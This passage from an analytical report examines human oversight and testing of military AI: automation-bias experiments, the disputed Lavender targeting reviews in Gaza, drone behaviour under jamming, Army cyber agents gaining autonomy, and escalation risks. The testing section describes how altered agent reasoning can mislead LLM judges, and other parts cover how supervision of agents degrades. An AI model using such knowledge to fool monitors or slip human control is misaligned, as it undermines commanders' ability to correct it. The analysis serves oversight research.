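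Changes in the size of a swarm can also affect an operator's accuracy and workload. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next. When it shrank by two, workload tended to stay higher than for people who had just watched a swarm of the smaller size. Losing a few drones may therefore do little to reduce an operator's workload immediately. The participants were online volunteers, and software could detect a missing drone automatically, so the study is better evidence about attention than about how many drones a trained operator can manage.

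### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries each identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as well tested.

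People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more, although changing an answer was often the right choice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

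| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched when the AI advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last row is hard to interpret. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so these figures would mean that participants rejected nearly nine in ten of the correct ones. The count probably includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from participants' confidence in their first answers.

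The difference in the first two rows is more convincing. It may reflect military education, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment can't establish the cause. The surveys were three years apart, the cadets were all at an American academy while the civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets did better in the practice rounds. The test also took only about 12 minutes, far less than a night shift.

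Even the cadets' lower rate matters when an operator makes many decisions. One decision every six seconds is 600 an hour. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and the operator follows 8.3% of those, the operator will act on about one wrong recommendation an hour, or about two at the civilian rate.

Participants in these experiments gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so real approval screens could produce worse results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before making their own. It also describes approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly confirm an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

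*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading a mammogram differs from matching an aircraft to a guide, so these rates don't apply to military work, but they suggest that experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions.

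The number of actions a supervisor can choose from also affects supervision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose each response. The software showed them one, two, four or all six possible actions, and they could also reject every action shown. People shown one action decided faster and more accurately, because the software always kept the correct action when there was one. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Showing two actions was enough to restore the sense of responsibility, but it did not improve accuracy compared with showing six.

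A single recommended strike with an "approve" button is a poor test of human judgement. Adding an obviously bad alternative would only create the appearance of choice. Asking officers for their own assessment before they see the recommendation would help more, though it takes time. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording when operators reject recommendations and why. A high approval rate could mean either reliable software or careless review. Commanders could tell these apart by inserting known errors during exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

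### Reported review times in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza for assassination. Fortune (2024) says the account relied on multiple sources within Israeli intelligence. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the investigation found that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male. They reportedly did so despite knowing that the system erred in about 10% of cases.

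The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In another part of the statement, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it says its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the legal definitions and further military restrictions. On its website, the IDF calls the claim that its AI systems select targets autonomously "completely false".

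UPI (2024) questions the distinction between a database and a target list. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported members would in effect list potential targets. Kahn and colleagues consider reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

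Some of these claims could be true together. A directive shows what analysts were supposed to do, but not how long they spent doing it. One officer's 20-second check doesn't establish the usual practice or rule out an earlier check by someone else. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

If the +972 account is right, the final check offered very little protection. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would review 180 an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Checking that a target was male could not show whether the software had mistaken him for a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the more important decision earlier, when they chose how much uncertainty to accept. Records of how long officers spent, what evidence they opened and which targets they rejected could settle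 much of this dispute, but none appear to be public.

### When jamming cuts the link

An operator's approval or veto is useless if it can't reach the drone. The drone then needs a rule that someone chose before launch.

| Behaviour | When it makes sense | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft is valuable and can find its way home | A cheap jammer can end the mission, and an opponent may follow the aircraft to its base |
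| Loiter | The interruption will probably be brief | The aircraft uses fuel and becomes an easier target |
| Continue | The task does little harm, or a person has already approved a specific target | The aircraft acts on old information and cannot receive a stop order |
| Abort by landing, ditching or disarming | A mistaken attack would be worse than losing the aircraft | The aircraft may injure people below or fall into enemy hands |

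The rule can combine these behaviours. A reconnaissance drone might loiter for two minutes, continue along its route if the link stays down, and return when its fuel falls to a set level. An armed drone could follow the same route but keep its weapon disabled.

Aircraft can technically continue a mission even in difficult conditions. *GURU* reports that DARPA's CODE programme let one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Those trials support the case for autonomous flight under jamming, but whether an aircraft should also attack under those conditions is a separate decision.

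A designer can make a drone either stop when ordered or continue only while it keeps receiving permission. Jamming blocks the stop order, but a drone that needs permission stops by itself when its last permission expires. If each permission lasts 60 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second can travel up to 1.2 kilometres after receiving its last one. A shorter period gives the commander tighter control but lets brief interference end the mission.

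Requiring fresh permission after a drone loses contact therefore seems the better default for weapons, even though some missions will be lost. If a drone could choose its own targets whenever it lost contact, an opponent could remove human control by jamming it, just when that control was most needed. The case for letting a drone continue is stronger when a person has already confirmed a particular vehicle as the target and the software only has to follow it for a few seconds, as with some Ukrainian drones.

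A supervisor may lose contact with only part of a swarm. Drones still in contact can relay a stop order to the rest, but if the group has split, one part may obey while the other carries on. Each drone therefore needs its own time limit on any permission to attack.

In electronic warfare, an aircraft that loses contact with its supervisor can stop jamming and keep flying, so stopping is a natural default. But if the jamming protects other aircraft, stopping may expose them to radar. The commander has to decide before the mission whether that risk is greater than the risk of jamming without supervision.

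### Limits on area, time and target type

Limits set before launch keep working when the link to the supervisor fails. The three most common restrict where a system may act, for how long and against what.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 198 of the others. If launchers and other vehicles are both spread evenly over 100 square kilometres, restricting the search to four square kilometres cuts the false alarms to about eight. However, the share of correct alarms remains 32%, because the smaller area contains proportionally fewer launchers too. The restriction reduces the number of mistakes without making any single identification more reliable. To improve reliability as well, the commander would have to choose an area where launchers make up a larger share of the vehicles.

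Time limits matter because information about an area goes out of date. A road that carried only military traffic at dawn may be full of refugees by noon. A commander whose evidence covers only the next 30 minutes is mostly guessing when permitting attacks for six hours.

Target limits are the hardest to enforce, because a rule that permits only launchers as targets depends on the classifier to identify them correctly. Restricting targets to objects that civilians rarely use, such as air-defence radars, makes mistakes less likely, though a decoy or an unfamiliar signal can still cause one.

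Area and time limits can also fail. If an opponent spoofs satellite navigation, a drone may cross a boundary while its software shows it inside. An independent position check, such as matching camera images to a stored map, reduces that risk. A fuel limit also offers some protection because it restricts how far the drone can fly even if its position estimate is wrong.

### The dispute over where control lies

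Some people argue that a human must control each individual attack. The British organisation Article 36 called for such "meaningful human control" in 2013. A person who considers one attack at a time can account for circumstances nobody foresaw, such as an ambulance stopping beside a targeted truck. This argument depends on the person having enough time and information to notice the ambulance.

Others hold that humans can exercise control through design, training and mission orders. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how militaries choose targets, argued in 2019 that control in existing operations is already distributed among many people. A pilot who releases a guided bomb may rely entirely on coordinates that others prepared. Much modern warfare works this way, but the people who prepared the coordinates usually examined a particular target. That examination is missing when orders let software find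 its own targets.

A third argument is that speed makes it untenable for a human to approve each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues, in a civilian context, that approving every action is inherently impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. The time budget supports this, but most of the requests in it need not concern attacks, and the argument is much weaker for the few that do.

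| | Reconnaissance | Electronic warfare | Drone swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack | Workable for target options, but does not reveal what the agents left out | Workable for starting a jamming mission, but not for each transmission | Workable for most strikes on ground targets if approval comes before the link fails |
| Control through design, training and orders | Needed for choosing where sensors look | The main form of control during the mission | Needed for movement and dividing tasks |
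| Speed rules out approval | Rarely true, since analysts often have minutes | True for responses within milliseconds | True for avoiding collisions and often for intercepting incoming drones |

In practice, the three positions conflict mainly over strikes that nobody has approved individually. If a swarm makes 50 requests in five minutes and only two concern strikes, an operator who leaves the other 48 to software has 150 seconds for each strike. The number of requests is therefore no reason to automate the strike decisions. Speed is a better argument for automatic defence against incoming missiles or drones, where waiting may mean losing the ship. Phalanx set that precedent in 1980, but its targets are much easier to distinguish from civilians than a truck on a road is.

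Human approval may not prevent a mistake even when there seems to be time for it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise drones flying alongside them. In the rush of combat, a pilot choosing from a list of targets could fail to notice that the software had wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat. Someone outside the cockpit would have more time to approve targets, but this arrangement would require another radio link.

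Human approval of each strike on a ground target therefore seems feasible and worth keeping in most cases, within limits set before launch. Sensor tasking, movement and most electronic responses can acceptably proceed within such limits without individual approval. The hardest case is a mobile target in a heavily jammed area, where requiring approval may let the target escape. A commander who accepts unsupervised attacks there should have strong evidence about what else is in the area.

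### How Army Cyber Command gives agents more freedom

US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, is gradually giving its AI agents more freedom. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for a few jobs, including data engineering. By October, the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

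The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer environment. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them operate on the Army's network. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force treats each agent like a human operator with basic skills and reduces the guardrails as the agent learns. Before giving an agent more freedom, the task force asks whether it can do a task on its own or a human should still check its work (MeriTalk, 2026).

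Expanding agents' authority in steps is a sensible way to introduce them because the command can observe their work before each step. Many actions on a computer network also leave logs, and people can undo some of these actions. This approach would be harder to apply to strikes, where one mistake may kill people and a war may differ greatly from the exercises before it.

Eubank said that, so far, none of the agents had strayed, but did not say how many tasks they had completed. It would take about 3,000 independent tasks without an error to show that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%. Retraining also changes the agent, so its earlier record may no longer fully apply.

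A supervisor's control also depends on when the agent's work is checked. Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop and that the agents' teams check in with human teams daily. A daily review can find a mistake and improve the next version, but it cannot prevent an action the agent has already taken. The public accounts don't specify which actions need approval beforehand.

Checking may also become less effective as the agents improve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can lose the skills they need to oversee agents' work. The command could reduce that risk by having people keep doing some of the tasks themselves.

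Under Project Griffin, a related Army effort, operators would supervise individual actions even less directly. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said the project's first awards would fund agents that respond to intruders automatically within parameters set by a human operator. Such an agent might disconnect an infected computer in seconds, before the intruder could reach other machines. If it misidentified a headquarters server as infected, it could cut off a unit just as quickly, so the operator would need to specify in advance which machines it may never disconnect.

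## What testing can establish before and after deployment

Commanders usually give software more freedom because it has performed well. A good record supports that decision only if the system and its surroundings stay close to what the testers examined. AI agents and their surroundings can both change soon after testing ends.

### An assurance case for a drone

An assurance case sets out why people should trust a system for a particular use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence that bears on them, and an argument that links the two. For example, one claim might be that a reconnaissance drone will stay inside a search area near a border.

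| Part | For this drone |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone stays inside its area on at least 99% of missions |
| Evidence | It flew 300 missions on a test range and never left the area |
| Argument | Missions near the border will resemble the flights on the range |

The testers tracked the drone accurately and reported all 300 flights, but satellite navigation worked normally on the range. Near the border, an opponent's false signals lead the drone across the boundary, so the flights no longer support the claim. The testers could fly more missions with false signals, or limit the claim to areas where the drone has a second way to check its position.

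Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of failure because it is easy to miss. A claim without evidence is an obvious gap, but a programme with clear claims and many results looks well tested even if nobody has examined the argument. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which someone outside the test organisation usually makes. That person also weighs cost, schedule and military need, and may reasonably accept an incomplete case in an emergency if the testers have made the gaps clear.

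### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

For their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems and extracted 240 distinct practices. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test underlying the practices, sorted them into four groups, and argued that agents weaken all eight.

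| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes; they can specify the inputs; the set of connected tools and platforms is fixed |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one process; evidence stays valid until someone declares a change; the goal stays the same |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
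| Supervisability | An operator has the understanding, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour |

Specifiability matters because testers cannot test every case, so they group similar cases and try one from each group. Suppose software that assigns units proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester might put them in one group and examine only the harmless one.

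Planning software is unstable when it gives two staffs different plans for the same problem, though neither has made a mistake. Each step builds on the one before, so small differences grow, and a single test run shows only one of many possible plans. Stored memory also gradually changes how the software behaves, but the usual rules do not require a new test because the software version stays the same.

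The planning system's three sub-agents can each pass their own tests but assume different timetables, a failure of composability that appears only when the orchestrator combines their plans. Testing the whole system could reveal the contradiction, but it requires many runs because results vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this normal variation.

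Human supervision may look adequate in a quiet trial, where an officer reviews three proposed reassignments an hour, but fail in a battle that produces many more. The study identifies this problem but does not assess remedies. Assessing them would require experiments with people.

The study has other limits. Its documents are public and mostly American, British or from NATO, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Formal documents also omit much of what experienced testers do. The researchers found their interviewees through personal relationships and ran no experiments. Most of the literature they used predates military agents, and many of the proposed remedies come from papers that were not peer reviewed. The study therefore gives good reasons to expect test results to carry over poorly, but does not estimate how poorly. Its case is strongest on memory and variation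 between runs, because experiments on civilian agents have measured both.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Let *p* be the unknown chance that the drone leaves its area on any one mission. If missions are independent, the chance of 300 missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

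If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would all pass without a failure at most about 5% of the time. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no failures occur, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 missions at that bound |
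|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation depends heavily on the flights being independent. Suppose the testers flew ten missions a day for 30 days, and the day's wind and radio conditions decided whether the drone would stay inside. Each day's ten flights would then have the same result, so the testers would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%.

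Testers have to choose whether to clear a drone's stored memory before each flight. Clearing it makes the trials comparable, but the results then apply only to a drone with no experience. If they keep the memory, the drone changes between flight 1 and flight 300, and neither version is exactly the same as the one that will fly a month later.

Test results can also stop applying when the drone gets a new tool. The 300 flights may show that the drone stays inside its boundary when it can only choose waypoints. If an engineer later connects a tool that requests changes to the boundary, the drone can leave its original area in a way it couldn't during the tests.

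The opponent causes the largest problem, because the 1% bound applies only to missions like those in the trials, and an opponent can create different conditions. Suppose false navigation signals were absent from the tests but affect 20% of wartime missions. If the drone leaves its area on 30% of those missions, its overall failure rate could be almost 7%, even with the 1% bound holding for the rest.

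Opponents also look for weaknesses instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. Suppose the drone always fails when two particular signals coincide, which normally happens on one mission in 1,000. A test of 300 random missions would have a 74% chance of missing the failure. An opponent who discovers the combination could produce it on every mission.

Hegseth's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release makes it harder to run large numbers of trials. Testers would need ten flights a day to complete 300 in that time and 100 a day to complete 3,000. Results from the previous model still help if the new one behaves similarly, but someone has to show that it does. Simulations can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but the conclusions then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

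### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues propose ten claims that are much narrower than "the system is safe". The claims cover the first three groups of assumptions but not supervisability. The table gives one possible source of evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has one defined role in stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions | An opponent can create others |
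| Evaluators can recognise bad plans behind acceptable answers | Checks on every step | Open-ended reasoning has no agreed standard |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules | Tests or proofs of the checker | Engineers must state each rule exactly |
| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeated runs of the same task | A baseline that keeps updating can hide slow change |
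| Testers can find the cause of a change | Logs, replays and altered memories | A replay covers only what the software recorded |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on an error | Tracing and repairing dependent records | Harm may come first |
| Departures from the results of component tests are measured and explained | Tests of different team arrangements | The combinations multiply |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Tests cover only some distortions |
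| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults planted at handovers | Real faults may differ |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Measures of coordination over time | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

The simplest first step is to limit the missions for which a system is approved. Companies that build automated cars define the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle, then sample test scenarios from that range. A force could similarly approve a drone only for daylight, moderate wind and areas with a recent map. It would give up some missions, but testers could check whether the drone works within those limits. This approach is harder in war than on roads because an opponent can push the drone outside the limits mid-flight, so the drone must also detect when that has happened.

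Checking a system's whole sequence of actions catches failures that checking only the result would miss. For example, a drone may return with the right photograph but have crossed a border without authorization. Testers can write a rule such as "approval must come before weapon release" and check the log of every run against it, regardless of how the model worded its output.

It is harder to test whether a plan was sensible. Some developers use a second language model as a judge, but in the first benchmark with expert annotations, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions can change a verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judge's false positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that these judges are better for finding cases that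 deserve attention than for certifying a system.

Testing provides stronger evidence about constraints enforced at run time, because testers are then checking a small program instead of a large model. Although they can't list everything a language model might propose, they can test whether a boundary checker rejects every waypoint outside a polygon, and sometimes prove that it does. That evidence still holds if the model changes, as long as the checker stays the same.

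The drone's assurance case would then depend on three narrower claims: every movement command passes through the checker, the checker holds the correct boundary, and the drone knows its position. Engineers can establish the first two by inspecting the software. The third requires tests against false signals and an independent source of position data. It remains the weak point of the case, so testers can concentrate their flights on it.

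Testers repeat a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory to measure how much the results normally vary, which gives them a baseline for judging later results. If a search takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a single search of 45 minutes would be unremarkable. But the average of 25 searches should vary by only about one minute (5 ÷ √25), so an average of 45 minutes would be strong evidence that something has changed. The cause could be a change in the agent or more difficult terrain. Testers also need a separate baseline for each type of mission, because a good overall average can hide serious problems in one type.

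### Monitoring in service and approvals that expire

Some evidence emerges only once a system is in use, so Richard and colleagues describe approval as ongoing. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory. Staff periodically feed the copy a sample of real mission data and compare its choices with those of the system in service. A growing difference suggests that accumulated memory has changed the behaviour of the system in service, but it does not show which version is better, because that system may have learned something useful.

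Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect that a drone has become less reliable. If a drone flies ten missions a day and the share in which it leaves its assigned area rises from 0.1% to 1%, the first failure after the change will take ten days on average. Recording how close the drone comes to the boundary gives useful information on every flight.

An approval can also expire. The US Food and Drug Administration has a related arrangement for medical devices, in which a manufacturer gets a limited range of later changes authorised in advance. Changes outside that range need a new review. Approval for the reconnaissance drone might have terms like these:

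| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 90 days pass | The approval ends unless new evidence supports renewal |
| The supplier issues a new model | Testers repeat a fixed set of missions |
| An engineer connects a new tool or agent | Testers re-examine the whole system |
| Behaviour leaves its measured range | A person must approve each flight until testers find the cause |
| The opponent introduces a new kind of jamming | The drone stays out of the affected area until tests cover it |

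Alistair Reid and colleagues write in a 2025 paper, cited by Richard and colleagues, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The whole system therefore needs to be reassessed when a new agent is added, even if that agent passed its own tests.

The 90-day limit in this example is arbitrary. Researchers have not established how much change should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. Expiring approvals also require someone responsible for them who can withdraw them, and enough staff to repeat the tests. Without these, officials will either renew approvals automatically or take useful equipment out of service.

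### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, when 106 were filled. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he called some of the office's work redundant and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

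Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the cyber assessment unit had nine of its former ten posts by January 2026, but the land warfare unit had five of 19. The reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies. Staff also told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.

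The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some of the reduction is harmless, because programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The low coverage of fast-track programmes is more worrying. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 as of February 2026, and its staff warned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. Military Times notes that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a system reaching troops with an undetected fault.

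The cuts also affected outside support. The Pentagon ended all the test office's tasks at the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

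Outsiders can now check less of the office's work. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article in *Responsible Statecraft*, the Pentagon's reason is that opponents could use AI to combine unclassified details to map weaknesses. The danger is plausible, but withholding the most sensitive details would address much of it without hiding whether a weapon worked. The same article reports a proposal to cut the office's budget by two-thirds in 2027.

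A second GAO report, published in October 2026, examined AI projects directly. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the full set. Still, continuous monitoring is one of those principles, and the division that helps teams apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Oliverio (2026) reports the same shortage in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

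It has also become harder to tell who would be responsible for an approval that expires. In autumn 2026, the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office after President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only its two top officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directs the Maven Smart System.

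### The case for fielding early

Delaying a useful system can also lead to deaths, because soldiers continue to face the danger it would have reduced. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025 when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". If an opponent changes its jamming every few weeks, a year-long test may be out of date before it ends. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that policy on autonomous weapons should change more often as threats and technology develop, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

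Companies make a similar case. Scale AI, quoted by Friar and Payne, calls for an "implementation-first mindset" in place of endless pilots. The company would profit from that change, but its argument has some merit. A pilot on a quiet range can't show how an agent performs with real users and against a real opponent, and years of further pilots may add little.

How much a force learns from early use depends on the task. An agent that sorts satellite images may handle 300 cases in an afternoon. Analysts can check every result, and a mistake wastes a few minutes of their time. An agent that selects targets handles fewer cases, and a mistake can kill people. The force may never find out whether a truck it destroyed was a launcher. Early fielding is therefore easy to defend for the image-sorting agent, but the targeting agent needs much stronger evidence before it is used.

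Learning from systems in use also requires people to collect results, investigate failures and withdraw approvals. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* accepts that the Pentagon needed to remove old barriers, but argues that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. The article adds that operators will learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails, which would defeat the purpose of fielding it quickly. It reports that the Pentagon missed the July deadline for first demonstrations of its Pace-Setting Projects. A force that fields systems early without tracking their performance accepts the extra risk but does not gain the knowledge meant to justify it.

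## How autonomous systems could escalate a conflict

A drone that passes every test can still make a conflict worse, because the outcome also depends on how the opponent reacts. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope. It is accidental if it follows from something nobody ordered, such as a misfire, and inadvertent if one side takes a deliberate step that the other finds more threatening than expected. Autonomous systems could cause both kinds by reacting faster than leaders can follow, sending signals that an opponent misreads, making it politically easier to use force, or triggering hostile responses from one another.

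### Reactions faster than leaders can follow

When a missile is seconds from a ship, the ship's software has to respond before any political leader knows about the attack. If more of a battle happens at that speed, leaders may learn what their forces have done only after the opponent has responded. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the related argument that AI will create a risk of "flash wars", a term that recalls sudden crashes in automated financial markets.

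Fast defences can also give leaders more time. If a ship shoots down the first missile, its government can find out who fired before deciding how to respond. There is no public record of the Phalanx ship gun starting a war in its automatic mode, but the gun only defends its own ship, so this is weak evidence about software that can also order a counterattack. Larger defensive systems have made fatal errors. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. Neither loss widened the Iraq war, because the victims were on the same side as the batteries, but shooting down a neutral country's aircraft might have done so.

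Slower software could also weaken control. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that decision support tools would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His argument is theoretical and applies only to the extent that leaders defer to such tools.

### Misread signals

Air forces often jam an opponent's radar shortly before they strike, so a defender may take jamming as a sign that bombers are on the way. A jammer that chooses its own responses could give this impression when its commander only wanted to protect a passing drone.

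Jamming is more alarming when it is unusual. Suppose that, in a crisis, a government sees a 10% chance of an attack on a given day and expects jamming before 90% of attacks. If jamming also occurs on 5% of days without an attack, detecting it raises the probability of an attack to 67%. If automated jammers are active on half of the days without an attack, detecting jamming raises the probability only to 17%. Routine jamming could therefore cause fewer false alarms, but it would also help an attacker hide its preparations. A government that knows this may keep its forces on higher alert all the time.

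Machines may also fail to understand human signals, such as when a captain holds fire to show that he wants to stop fighting. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signalling, especially de-escalation. Language models have since become much better at interpreting diplomatic statements, but the small network that controls a jammer doesn't process language.

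### The lower political cost of sending machines

A government that hesitates to send a crew along a disputed coast may readily send a drone, because no crew can be killed or captured. Its opponent may be quicker to shoot at it for the same reason. Both effects would lead to more incidents.

However, each incident involving a drone may be easier to contain. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US Navy surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American plane nearby but had chosen not to. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that wargame players retaliated less forcefully for the loss of a drone than for that of a crewed aircraft.

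The overall risk of escalation depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones triple the number of incidents but each is only a quarter as likely to escalate, the risk falls by about a quarter. If they cause ten times as many incidents, with the same reduced chance of escalation, the risk rises to two and a half times its original level. Nobody has measured either number well enough to tell whether drones raise or lower the risk.

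RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker expects a weaker response to the loss of a drone, which is easier to absorb. However, players in RAND's wargame did not necessarily see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment to allies.

### Automated systems that provoke each other

Two automated systems can escalate even if each follows its rules correctly. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' programs were pricing a textbook on flies in response to each other. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at about 1.27 times the first one's. The price passed $23 million before anyone intervened.

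A simple model of a conflict works the same way. Side A answers each action with *a* times the intensity of B's last action, and B answers with *b* times the intensity of A's. One exchange consists of one response from each side:

intensity after *n* exchanges = starting intensity × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

The conflict grows if the product of the two multiples is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, the product is 1.2, and ten exchanges multiply the intensity about sixfold (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though B always answers with less force than it received.

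Misperception can also escalate a conflict. Suppose both sides intend to match the other's action exactly, but their sensors overestimate it by 10%. Each response is then 1.1 times the action that prompted it, and after each side has responded once, the action is 1.21 times its original size. The conflict therefore grows even though both sides follow a policy of strict proportionality.

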